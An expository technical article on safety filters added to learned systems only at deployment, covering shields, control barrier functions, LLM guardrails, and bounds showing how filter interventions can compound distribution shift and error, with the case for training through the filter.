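# Safety constraints added only at deployment, and how they can compound distribution shift

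## Where a safety constraint can be placed, and what changes when it comes late

A safety constraint on a learned system is a rule about what the system must not do. A vehicle must not leave its lane, a robot arm must not strike a person, and a chatbot must not explain how to build a weapon. Engineers can apply such a rule during training, or they can train the system without it and then add a separate mechanism that blocks or changes the system's outputs. Builders of robots, industrial controllers and language models all use the second option, mostly for practical reasons. However, repeatedly altering a system's outputs can lead it into situations it wasn't trained on, where it can make more mistakes and so trigger more alterations.

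Suppose developers train a delivery robot at night in the empty corridors of an office building, where it learns to carry parcels from the lift to each door. It learns a *policy*, a rule that turns what the robot observes (distances to the walls, heading, speed) into an action, here a command to the wheels. The policy's *state distribution* is how often the robot encounters each situation while running it. This robot's distribution is narrow. It drives down the middle of the corridor, so it nearly always measures equal distances to left and right, and it hardly ever stands at an angle ten centimetres from a wall. That would be an *out-of-distribution state*, one that was absent or very rare in training.

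In the morning people arrive, and the developers add a *safety filter*, a mechanism outside the policy that checks each proposed action and passes, changes or blocks it. This one steers the robot away from people. An *intervention* is any case where the filter changes or blocks a proposed action. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations met at deployment and those met in training, and the robot now faces one from two sources. The people are new, with or without the filter. The filter also pushes the robot off the middle line and towards the walls, where the policy alone would not have gone. Measuring the filter's contribution requires comparing the robot with and without it in the same busy corridor, preferably in a simulator, because comparing the busy corridor with the empty one mixes the two sources.

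### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | During training | At deployment | What the policy has experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | The policy learns the task alone | Its actions go straight to the world | No interventions in training, and none afterwards |
| Constraint in training only | Penalties or limits discourage unsafe actions | Its actions go straight to the world | No interventions afterwards; safety rests on what the policy learned |
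| Filter at deployment only | The policy's actions go straight to the world | The filter passes, changes or blocks them | Interventions begin only after learning has stopped |
| The same filter in both | The filter passes, changes or blocks actions | The same filter does the same | Interventions and their results, from the start |

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, developers commonly apply safety constraints only during training. They subtract reward for unsafe behaviour, or set up the learning as a constrained optimisation problem. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these soft constraints. The policy usually grows safer with enough training, but there is no formal guarantee, and an unfamiliar state at deployment can still lead to an unsafe action. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues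 (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, also point out that a policy can stay within a limit on average cost while single runs end in catastrophe.

That gap is the main argument for a filter, and there are good reasons to add one late. One design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) works on a policy that has already stopped learning, and the policy needs no information about the filter. The paper counts this as a big advantage. In robotics, the available data often make adding a filter late the only option. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the large collections of demonstrations from which robots now learn were recorded without such a safety mechanism running.

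Using the same filter in training and deployment, or *training through the filter*, avoids the shift caused by adding the filter only at deployment, but the filter then has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain why by considering two ways to train the learner when the filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. If the developers punish the unsafe proposal, the learner has a reason to avoid it, but the final policy may still make unsafe proposals. If they give the proposal the reward the substitute earned, the learner has no reason to avoid it.

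Language models seldom fit a single row of the table, because their developers train them to refuse harmful requests and then add filters of a different kind around them. The problem described here depends on whether a model's training included interventions by the filter used at deployment. A model trained to refuse has learned under a constraint, but its training may never have included those interventions.

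### How the filters act

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. The monitor has to account for more than the next moment, because a car driving toward a cliff at full speed from one metre away has broken no rule yet, but no command can save it. Wang and colleagues therefore define a safe set as a set of permitted states where, from every state, some sequence of commands keeps the system in the set. A filter built on such a set intervenes well before the system is close to breaking a rule, in states where nothing looks wrong.

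A *shield* is a filter that engineers compute from a formal model of the environment and a formal safety rule, mostly for reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to two litres a second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. To allow for the worst case, the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. It can remove "open" from the list of actions before the policy chooses, or replace "open" with a safe action after the policy proposes it. Only the second method leaves the policy's own procedure for choosing unchanged.

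For continuous commands such as speed and steering there is no list to strike from, and engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. So $h$ may fall quickly deep inside the region, more slowly near the edge, and not at all on it. If the proposal fails the test, the filter applies the nearest command that passes. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, put this into the form of a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a controller can solve in real time. For the delivery robot,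 let $h$ be the distance to a person standing still, minus half a metre, and let $\alpha(h)$ equal $h$ per second. Two metres away, the robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second; one metre away, at 0.5. If it heads slightly to one side of the person, the smallest correction trims the approaching part of its motion and leaves the sideways part, and its path bends.

Predictive filters also make the smallest safe correction, but they find it by simulation. At each step, the filter searches for a series of commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal and brings the system to a region known to be safe. It applies the first command, then searches again. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a filter that predicted 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead for a simulated small quadrotor.

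Stop-and-hold fallbacks switch to a prepared manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, whenever waiting longer might make that manoeuvre impossible, however far it is from what the policy proposed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several filters that rely on such a backup. Model predictive shielding simulates a single control interval under the policy followed by the backup manoeuvre, and switches at once if the simulated path is unsafe. Gatekeeper searches for the longest stretch the policy can safely keep control before the backup takes over. Kim and colleagues stress that because these filters check whether the backup would work, they may override a policy that would have stayed safe by itself. Those overrides add no safety, and they disturb the policy as much as necessary ones do.

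A safety filter around a language model, or around an agent built on one, is called a *guardrail*. Many guardrails are output classifiers, in which a second model reads the finished reply, assigns it to a category such as self-harm or hate speech, and blocks or flags it. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as examples. They observe that developers can update such classifiers easily, but that a fixed list of categories misses subtler harms. A filter can also change a reply instead of blocking it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical filter, in the control engineering sense, for a conversation about using a microwave. The filter detects that the assistant's answer could lead to an accident later and changes the wording to specify a microwave-safe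 bowl.

Token masking works earlier, while the model is generating the text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and picking from them. The mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, and the model picks from the rest, much as a preemptive shield removes actions from a list. Ramnauth and colleagues cite Outlines, a software library that turns a pattern or data format into such a mask. This guarantees only that the text has a valid form, and the text can lose fluency or accuracy if the pattern fits the task badly.

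When a language model acts as an agent, its actions include tool calls, which are requests to other software to send an email, run a program or change a database. A tool-call guardrail inspects each request before the software carries it out. Ramnauth and colleagues describe GuardAgent, which translates a written safety policy into code that rejects or modifies unsafe actions, and VeriGuard, whose developers verify the policy beforehand so that a monitor can check each action against it.

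### Three routes to unfamiliar input

An intervention can move the system into an unfamiliar state, as with the delivery robot near the wall. Römer and colleagues argue that filters that steer a robot around moving objects harm policies learned from demonstrations because the detour takes the robot outside the region the demonstrations covered. A filter that only slows the robot along its intended path avoids the detour, but even standing still can be unfamiliar to the policy if the robot was always moving in the demonstrations. Römer and colleagues therefore gave their policy camera images and joint angles but no explicit velocities.

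A late constraint can also leave a policy's memory at odds with what was done, if the policy carries an internal summary of the past from step to step. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies such a policy steering a drone through traffic. While a pilot or a collision-avoidance system overrides it, the policy keeps proposing turns that nobody executes, and its memory keeps updating on observations that result from the override's manoeuvres. A policy that uses only the current state doesn't have this problem. Conrad and colleagues count basic stabilisation and split-second avoidance as unaffected, since the controller can compute a fresh command without any history. A chatbot can have the same problem if a filter rewrites the reply on the user's screen but leaves the original in the conversation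 record that the model reads next.

Control engineers know an older form of the memory problem as integrator windup. A controller that adds up its past errors keeps adding while a hard limit clips its command, and it must remove the excess before it can track its target again. *Control of Linear Dynamical Systems with Operational Constraints* (2026) reports an aircraft simulation in which clipping the command to the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down, wound up the integrator and delayed tracking.

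Finally, the policy's action may no longer have the effect it had in training. Oh and colleagues give this an exact form. Write $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter lets through. With the filter in place, the policy faces

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)).$$

The two agree wherever the filter is inactive and can differ wherever it intervenes. In the corridor, the command "forward" used to move the robot forward, but beside a person it now makes the robot swerve or does nothing. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a typical result, *chattering*, in which a controller repeatedly commands a move across a limit and the filter repeatedly stops it, so the machine jerks back and forth. This can happen even in a spot the robot has visited many times, because the filter has changed what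 the action does there. Retraining the policy on a wider range of places would therefore not fix it.

### Interventions that end the run and interventions that do not

Some interventions end the run, as when the filter shuts the robot down until a technician comes or closes the conversation. The user loses the task, perhaps needlessly, but the policy never has to act in the situation the filter created, so ten shutdowns in ten separate deliveries lose only those ten deliveries.

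After other interventions, the policy continues. Conrad and colleagues call the moment when it regains control the *handback*, and they stress that an override can deal with the immediate hazard but leave the policy unable to resume safely. A policy that achieves *recovery*, meaning a return to familiar situations after a disturbance, is disrupted by the intervention only once. A policy that does not recover is more likely to err again, and the next error may require another intervention, which takes it further from what it learned. This is *compounding error*: each mistake leads to situations where further mistakes are more likely, so error grows with time, and ten interventions in one delivery may have a single cause.

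The same type of filter can fall under either case. When a tool-call guardrail rejects a request, it can end the agent's run, or it can return an error message and let the agent try something else. The agent's errors can compound only if the run continues.

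## How error grows after a filter intervenes: the mathematical bounds

The mathematics of compounding error comes from *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. It concerns the policy's own mistakes, not a filter's interventions, but both leave the policy in a situation its training did not cover, and it has to continue from there.

The usual guarantees in machine learning require test inputs to come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A policy breaks this requirement because its actions influence what it observes next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the extra loss from imitation can then grow with the square of the length of the task.

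### Why the cost can grow with the square of the run

Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. For the delivery robot, a step might cost 1 if the robot is stuck or off its route and 0 otherwise. Let $e$ be the policy's error rate in the states the expert visits, meaning the average share of steps on which it picks a different action from the expert's. Developers can estimate $e$ from recordings they kept out of training, without ever running the policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

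$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), give a short version of the argument. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has only met states that the expert meets. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$, the error rate in the expert's states at that step. Now assume the worst, that the policy never finds its way back and every remaining step costs the full 1. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs at most $T-t+1$, and the sum over all steps is

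$$Te_1 + (T-1)e_2 + \dots + e_T \;\le\; T(e_1 + \dots + e_T) \;=\; T^2 e.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that this mistake can ruin.

For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that falls between the two. A learner predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With the same run length and error rate, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times the 0.1 expected if mistakes did not affect later steps.

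The bound limits how much a policy can lose, but a particular policy may lose far less. Ross and Bagnell's own example of quadratic growth relied on one badly chosen policy. Rajaraman and colleagues found that *behaviour cloning*, which is plain supervised learning on the expert's actions, loses nothing on that example after a single recorded run. They then constructed other problems where no learner can avoid quadratic growth. With $|S|$ possible states and $N$ expert runs to learn from, every learner loses at least on the order of $|S|T^2/N$ on some problem. In these problems, a learner that reaches a state absent from its data has to guess, and with constant probability it fails to recover for the rest of the run.

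### What changes when a mistake is reparable

Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT e_\pi,$$

where $e_\pi$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, not those the expert reaches.

The bound follows from comparing a series of runs. The expert controls every step of the first run. The policy controls the first step of the second run, the first two steps of the third, and so on until it controls a whole run, with the expert controlling any remaining steps. Consecutive runs differ only in who controls one step. If the policy would choose the expert's action at that step, the expected cost stays the same. Otherwise, it rises by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ changes gives a total increase of at most $uTe_\pi$.

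If the delivery robot drifts towards a wall and an expert could bring it back in four steps, $u$ is about 4, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If a wrong turn sends the robot down the stairs, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound grows quadratically again.

Developers can measure $e_\pi$ only by running the policy, and it may be much higher than the error rate on the recordings. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), which trains the policy on the states it reaches. Developers first train a policy on the expert's runs. They let this policy act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert which action would have been right in each. They add these answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat. In early rounds the expert can control some steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that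 a better one would never reach.

If DAgger runs for a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, with enough data in each, at least one of its policies has an extra cost of at most $uTe_N$ plus a constant, where $e_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Its guarantee still contains $u$, so it helps most where recovery is possible. Rajaraman and colleagues show that in the worst case even a learner that can question the expert during its own runs does no better than behaviour cloning, though they add that this need not hold on the more structured problems found in practice.

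If a policy will run behind a filter but DAgger collects its states with the filter off, the expert never labels the situations that the filter's interventions create.

### From mistakes to interventions

None of these three papers deals with safety filters, so the calculation below applies their argument to filters and is not a published theorem. Its starting point, that interventions can shift the state distribution, has been published. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper adds that the shifted distribution depends on the policy, the filter and the environment together, so developers generally cannot match it in advance.

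Take two runs of the delivery robot from the same starting point, with the same people in the corridor and the same random events. One has the filter and the other does not. The two runs are identical until the first intervention, just as the learner and the expert are identical until the first mistake. Let $d$ be the chance that the filter intervenes on a given step if it has not done so before. The chance that it has intervened by step $t$ is $1-(1-d)^t$, and summing this over the run gives the expected number of steps from the first intervention on:

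$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-d)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-d)\left(1-(1-d)^T\right)}{d}.$$

With $T=200$ and $d=0.01$, the filter intervenes at least once in 87% of runs, and the formula gives about 114 steps, all of them off course if the policy never recovers. If instead every disturbance lasts at most five steps and the filter keeps intervening at the same rate, it intervenes twice per run on average, and the policy spends at most about 10 steps off course.

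Quadratic growth is clearest when interventions are rare. At $d=0.001$ without recovery, the expected number of off-course steps is about 19 in a run of 200 and about 71 in a run of 400, so doubling the run nearly quadruples the number. With five-step recovery, the expected number is at most 1 in the shorter run and at most 2 in the longer one. At higher intervention rates the growth slows, because most runs are already off course and the number of off-course steps can't exceed the length of the run.

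Although $d$ takes the place of $e$ in this argument, developers have less control over $d$. More demonstrations usually lower $e$, but $d$ also depends on how many people use the corridor and how cautious the filter is. Treating $d$ as constant is a simplification, since people tend to arrive in groups. If interventions cluster but their average number stays the same, fewer runs contain any.

Ross and colleagues also define $u$ with the expert taking over after the mistake, whereas after an intervention the learned policy has to recover on its own. An expert who could recover in five steps may never have needed to while recording demonstrations, in which case the policy has no example to copy.

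These sums count the harm that interventions cause but omit the harm that the filter prevents. If a collision is as bad as 1,000 steps off course, interventions that each cause five steps off course are worth accepting if at least one in 200 prevents a collision. Without recovery, the filter has to prevent far more harm to be worth using, but it may still do so.

### When interventions cause more interventions

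A model with two states, on course and off course, shows what happens over a long run. On each step, a policy that is on course has a probability $d$ of an intervention that puts it off course. A policy that is off course returns with probability $r$. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If $p$ is the share of time off course, then $(1-p)d = pr$, and so

$$p = \frac{d}{d+r}.$$

At $d=0.01$ and $r=0.2$, the average disturbance lasts five steps and the policy is off course 4.8% of the time. If $r$ falls to 0.01, the average disturbance lasts 100 steps and the policy is off course 50% of the time.

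Being off course probably makes further interventions more likely for the robot, because it has less room near a wall and the policy's commands are less reliable there. The calculation so far has not included this effect. Suppose that recovery takes five steps in a row without an intervention, and that $q$ is the chance of an intervention on each step while the policy is off course. Each new intervention restarts the count, so the expected time to recover is $\left((1-q)^{-5}-1\right)/q$ steps. In the table, the on-course intervention rate stays at 1% and only $q$ varies.

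| Chance of an intervention per step while off course | Expected steps to recover | Long-run share of time off course | Interventions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 6.5% | 16 |
| 30% | 16.5 | 14% | 51 |
| 50% | 62 | 38% | 198 |

Going from 1% to 10% makes little difference, but going from 30% to 50% nearly quadruples the recovery time. In the bottom row, the filter is active on a fifth of all steps, but only about 6 of its 198 interventions happen while the policy is on course. The other 192 happen during recoveries from earlier interventions. An engineer who read only the intervention log might overestimate how dangerous the corridor is.

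Most filters that make the smallest safe correction do not consider the later corrections it may lead to. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that also uses a learned estimate of future interventions when it chooses among safe commands. Using this estimate does not reduce the set of states in which the filter can find a safe command. The paper's bound on the total cost of interventions contains error terms that can grow with run length, so it does not rule out compounding over long runs.

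### Bounding the loss from the size of the changes

Another way to bound the possible loss is to measure how much the filter changes the policy's behaviour. Reinforcement learning theorists usually work with reward instead of cost. They weight a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ the weights add up to 100, so the policy is in effect judged over about 100 steps. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of the policy alone, and $V(\tilde\pi)$ the same quantity for the policy with its filter.

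The main tool is the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the gain or loss from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the unfiltered policy, compared with following that policy from $s$ onward. The equation averages this advantage over the states and actions of the filtered run, giving earlier steps more weight. *Performance Difference Lemma*, a short teaching note, derives the equation by changing one action at a time and adding up the differences, much as Ross and colleagues do with their series of runs.

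The lemma is exact, but using it requires the states of the filtered run, which developers may not have before deployment. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, use it to derive a bound that needs only two worst-case numbers:

$$V(\pi) - V(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the advantage in any state, and $\delta$ limits how much the filter changes the policy's action probabilities in any state. Jun and Joa measure this change by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability with the filter to its probability without it, averaged over the actions the filter outputs. It is zero if the filter changes nothing.

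At $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is about $14{,}000\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\delta}$. The lemma already caps the loss at $100\,\varepsilon$ for any filter, because an average advantage cannot be lower than $-\varepsilon$. Jun and Joa's bound therefore improves on this cap only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005. A filter that raised the chance of braking from 50% to 51% in a single state would produce a divergence of 0.0002, which is above that threshold.

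Much of this looseness is avoidable. Because the policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero, the lemma gives a bound of $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\delta}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is 99 times smaller than the looser one, and it improves on the simple cap whenever $\delta$ is below 0.5.

The published expression has the same form as one that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) prove in *Constrained Policy Optimization* for small updates during training. In their setting, the algorithm picks an update whose average advantage in the old policy's states is at least zero, so only the shift in states can cause a loss. A filter picks actions for safety, so it isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. Jun and Joa's inequality still follows from the direct argument when $\gamma$ is at least one half, but it can fail for smaller values. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the permitted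 loss also approaches zero, although changing the first action can still reduce reward.

A more practical problem arises when a filter replaces an action. If the policy would never have chosen the substitute, the calculation divides by a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, and the bound no longer limits the loss. This need only happen in one state, because $\delta$ must cover the divergence in every state. If a policy always picks the same action in a given state, every intervention has this effect. It also happens when a policy draws continuous commands from a bell curve and the filter outputs one exact command. Jun and Joa model the filter's output as a bell curve whose width shrinks to zero, which sends the divergence to infinity, but their theorem requires a finite $\delta$. They report rewards from their parking simulations but no value for $\delta$.

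Counting interventions avoids the infinity. Steps on which the filter changes nothing drop out of the comparison, and each change can lower the advantage by at most $2\varepsilon$. If $k$ is the share of steps with an intervention, weighted towards early steps as before, the lemma gives

$$V(\pi) - V(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{2\varepsilon k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, an intervention rate of 1% allows a loss of $2\varepsilon$, and a rate of 20%, as in the bottom row of the table above, allows $40\varepsilon$. Developers have to measure $k$ with the filter running, because otherwise it omits interventions caused by earlier ones. These losses are again upper bounds, and the filtered policy may well get a higher return than the unfiltered one if the reward penalizes collisions. The comparison also assumes a fixed policy, whereas Oh and colleagues prove an optimality result for policies trained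 with the filter in place.

### When the length of the run stops mattering

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) credit Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that, for imitation learning with discrete actions, switching to the log loss in training can remove the harmful effect of long runs. The log loss penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action.

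A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Recordings of $n$ runs contain $nT$ examples, so if the same policy is used at every step, its error rate can fall in proportion to $1/(nT)$. The term $T^2e$ then becomes $T/n$. If the total cost of a run also stays between 0 and 1 regardless of its length, another factor of $T$ disappears, leaving $1/n$. The result of Foster and colleagues requires both that the total cost stay within a fixed range and that the learning problem not become more complex as runs get longer.

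This guarantee for behaviour cloning offers little protection against a filter added late, because it depends on a well-trained policy seldom leaving the expert's path. A filter pushes the policy off that path however many runs it learned from. Error can also grow quadratically again when the policy cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, for example because the expert could see things that the robot's camera does not show. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines a condition on the problem under which efficient algorithms still avoid quadratic growth.

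### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Robots add a difficulty because their motor commands vary continuously. If the expert turns the wheels by 10 degrees and the policy turns them by 10.01, Ross and Bagnell's method counts a mistake. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) show that a learner given $n$ exact examples can approximate a simple function to within about $1/n$ and still have an error rate of 1, because it almost never outputs the exact value. The bound $T^2e$ is then larger than the total loss from failing on every step.

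Measuring the distance between the commands avoids this problem, but the error can then grow even faster. Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems in which small disturbances die out, both when the system runs without control and when the expert controls it, and the expert's commands vary smoothly with the state. A learner can copy the expert closely on the recorded states. Yet every algorithm that produces a smooth policy, with no memory and the same amount of randomness in every state, fails on at least one of these problems, where its error in use grows at least in proportion to $1.05^T$, up to a fixed limit. Over 200 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 17,000.

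The construction uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. In both, the recorded states near the target lie along a line and don't show how to correct a sideways displacement. A policy that copies the expert along the line must still react to such a displacement in some way, and the number $a$ represents that reaction. With one choice of the construction's settings, each step multiplies the displacement by $1.4+a$ in one system and by $-0.9+a$ in the other, where a negative factor means that the displacement changes sides. Choosing $a=-1.4$ removes the displacement in one step in the first system but multiplies its size by 2.3 at every step in the second. The best compromise is $a=-0.25$, which makes the displacement grow by 15% a step in both.

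If the system is unstable without control, then for every learning algorithm, including those whose policies have memory, there is a problem on which the error grows in proportion to $2^T$ until it reaches a limit.

A filter that steers a robot around a person causes this kind of sideways displacement, usually a much larger one than a small copying error would. If the displacement grows 5% a step, one centimetre becomes more than a metre after 95 steps. These are worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the expert can steady the system and the recorded states are spread out in all directions around the usual path, the error of a smooth policy grows only in proportion to $T$.

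Zhang and colleagues apply this to data collection by adding random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include the expert's corrections. They prove that the method prevents error from growing exponentially, without the repeated rounds of labelling that DAgger requires.

If a system damps disturbances by itself, *action chunking* has been shown to be enough to limit error growth. The policy predicts several commands at once, and the robot carries them out before running the policy again. Robot arms often damp disturbances because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position. If a filter changes one command in a chunk, the effect fades while the robot carries out the rest. But the remaining commands still follow the original path, so if the filter intervened to avoid a person who hasn't moved, it may have to intervene again.

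## What theory says about training through the filter

The bounds on compounding error apply to a policy that stopped learning before the filter was added. A policy that trains through the filter can learn from the filter's interventions. Oh and colleagues prove that, if the filter is ideal, such a policy can do as well as any policy that never breaks the safety rule.

### The filter as part of the environment

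The filtered environment of Oh and colleagues follows the rule $P_\phi$ given earlier, so proposing an action $a$ has the same effect as taking the corrected action $\phi(s,a)$, and the policy receives the reward for the corrected action. The policy needs no information about the filter. It learns that the robot swerves near a person just as it might learn that the robot slides on a wet floor.

To define the ideal filter, Oh and colleagues first mark the states that count as failures, such as a collision, and then take the largest safe set (as defined earlier), $\Omega^*$. From a state outside $\Omega^*$, no fixed policy can rule out an eventual failure. For example, a delivery robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. If a wall is 40 centimetres ahead and too close to steer clear of, the robot is already outside $\Omega^*$.

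An action is safe if the system is certain to be inside $\Omega^*$ afterward. A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and passes every safe proposal unchanged. The replacement may be any safe action, so a filter that brakes hard and one that slows the system slightly can both be perfect.

The theorem has three parts:

- Safe learning: a system that starts inside $\Omega^*$ stays there throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
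- Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with unchanging rules, bounded rewards and discounting also converges in the filtered environment, provided its usual conditions on exploration and step size hold there.
- Optimality: if a policy's return in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then at deployment behind the same filter its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any always-safe policy can achieve.

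The proof of optimality starts from the equation for the best achievable return in the filtered environment,

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action $\phi(s,a)$. As $a$ runs through all possible proposals, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe actions. No unsafe action gets through, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions, which is the equation for the best always-safe policy. Discounting ensures that this equation has only one solution, so the two best returns are equal. A nearly optimal policy then keeps its return at deployment because the same filter turns its proposals into the same actions.

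The safety part holds for any policy, so it also covers a filter added late, but the optimality part does not cover that case. Suppose the robot reaches a junction where a short corridor is worth 10 points if it gets through and a long corridor is always worth 6. On nine trips in ten, someone is standing in the short corridor, and the filter responds to "forward" by sending the robot back to base for 0 points. A policy trained without the filter, on a reward that ignores collisions, learns to take the short corridor. When the filter is added, that policy averages 1 point. A policy trained through the filter is equally safe and can learn to take the long corridor and earn 6.

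A smaller correction doesn't generally close this gap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) point out that the safe action closest to the one the policy would have chosen may not be the best safe action. If a person ahead rules out every heading from 10 degrees left to 15 degrees right, the smallest correction to a straight path steers the robot left, even if the left side is a dead end. For learners that estimate the value of each action, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the highest-valued safe action instead of choosing freely and correcting afterwards.

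### Which systems meet the assumptions

Real filters are usually stricter than a perfect one. The control barrier filter described earlier limits the delivery robot's approach to 0.5 metres per second when it is one metre from a person standing still. With the brakes assumed here, the robot could approach at 1 metre per second and still stop half a metre from the person. The proof extends to a stricter filter if it leaves every action it permits unchanged and maps every other action to a permitted one. Training then finds the best policy that the filter permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy. For example, if the filter requires a metre of clearance in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the robot will never get past a person standing in the middle, however long it trains.

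Filters can also be too lenient, especially filters learned from data. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a neural network to correct the commands of a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They prove an equivalence like that of Oh and colleagues for a perfect filter. They note that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the proof guarantees nothing about the deployed robot. In a simulated task of walking while keeping clear of a protected region, the robot was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter.

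That robot can also start outside the largest safe set, for example after a hard push, where even a perfect filter has no safe action to choose. Zhang, Singh and colleagues train the filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm in such cases. In their tests, the robot sacrificed its balance to fall away from the person.

The optimality result no longer holds if developers replace the filter after training, even if both filters are perfect. For example, a robot's policy may have learned to propose "forward" when the robot is beside a person, because the training filter turned that action into a gentle swerve. If the new filter turns "forward" into a full stop, the robot stands still until the person leaves. Replacing the filter is harmless only if the policy already proposes actions that both filters pass. Changing the task is easier, because Oh and colleagues note that developers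 can reuse one filter for any number of tasks as long as the machine's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same, although they train a new policy for each task.

The theorem also requires the filter to always treat the same proposal in the same state the same way. If operators widen the safety margin during busy hours, a policy that can't observe the hour learns a compromise between two environments. Letting the policy observe the hour makes the hour part of the state, so the theorem applies again. A filter that is still learning is harder to handle. Zhang, Singh and colleagues keep their filter fixed during each policy update, so each update has a well-defined filtered environment, but that environment changes between updates.

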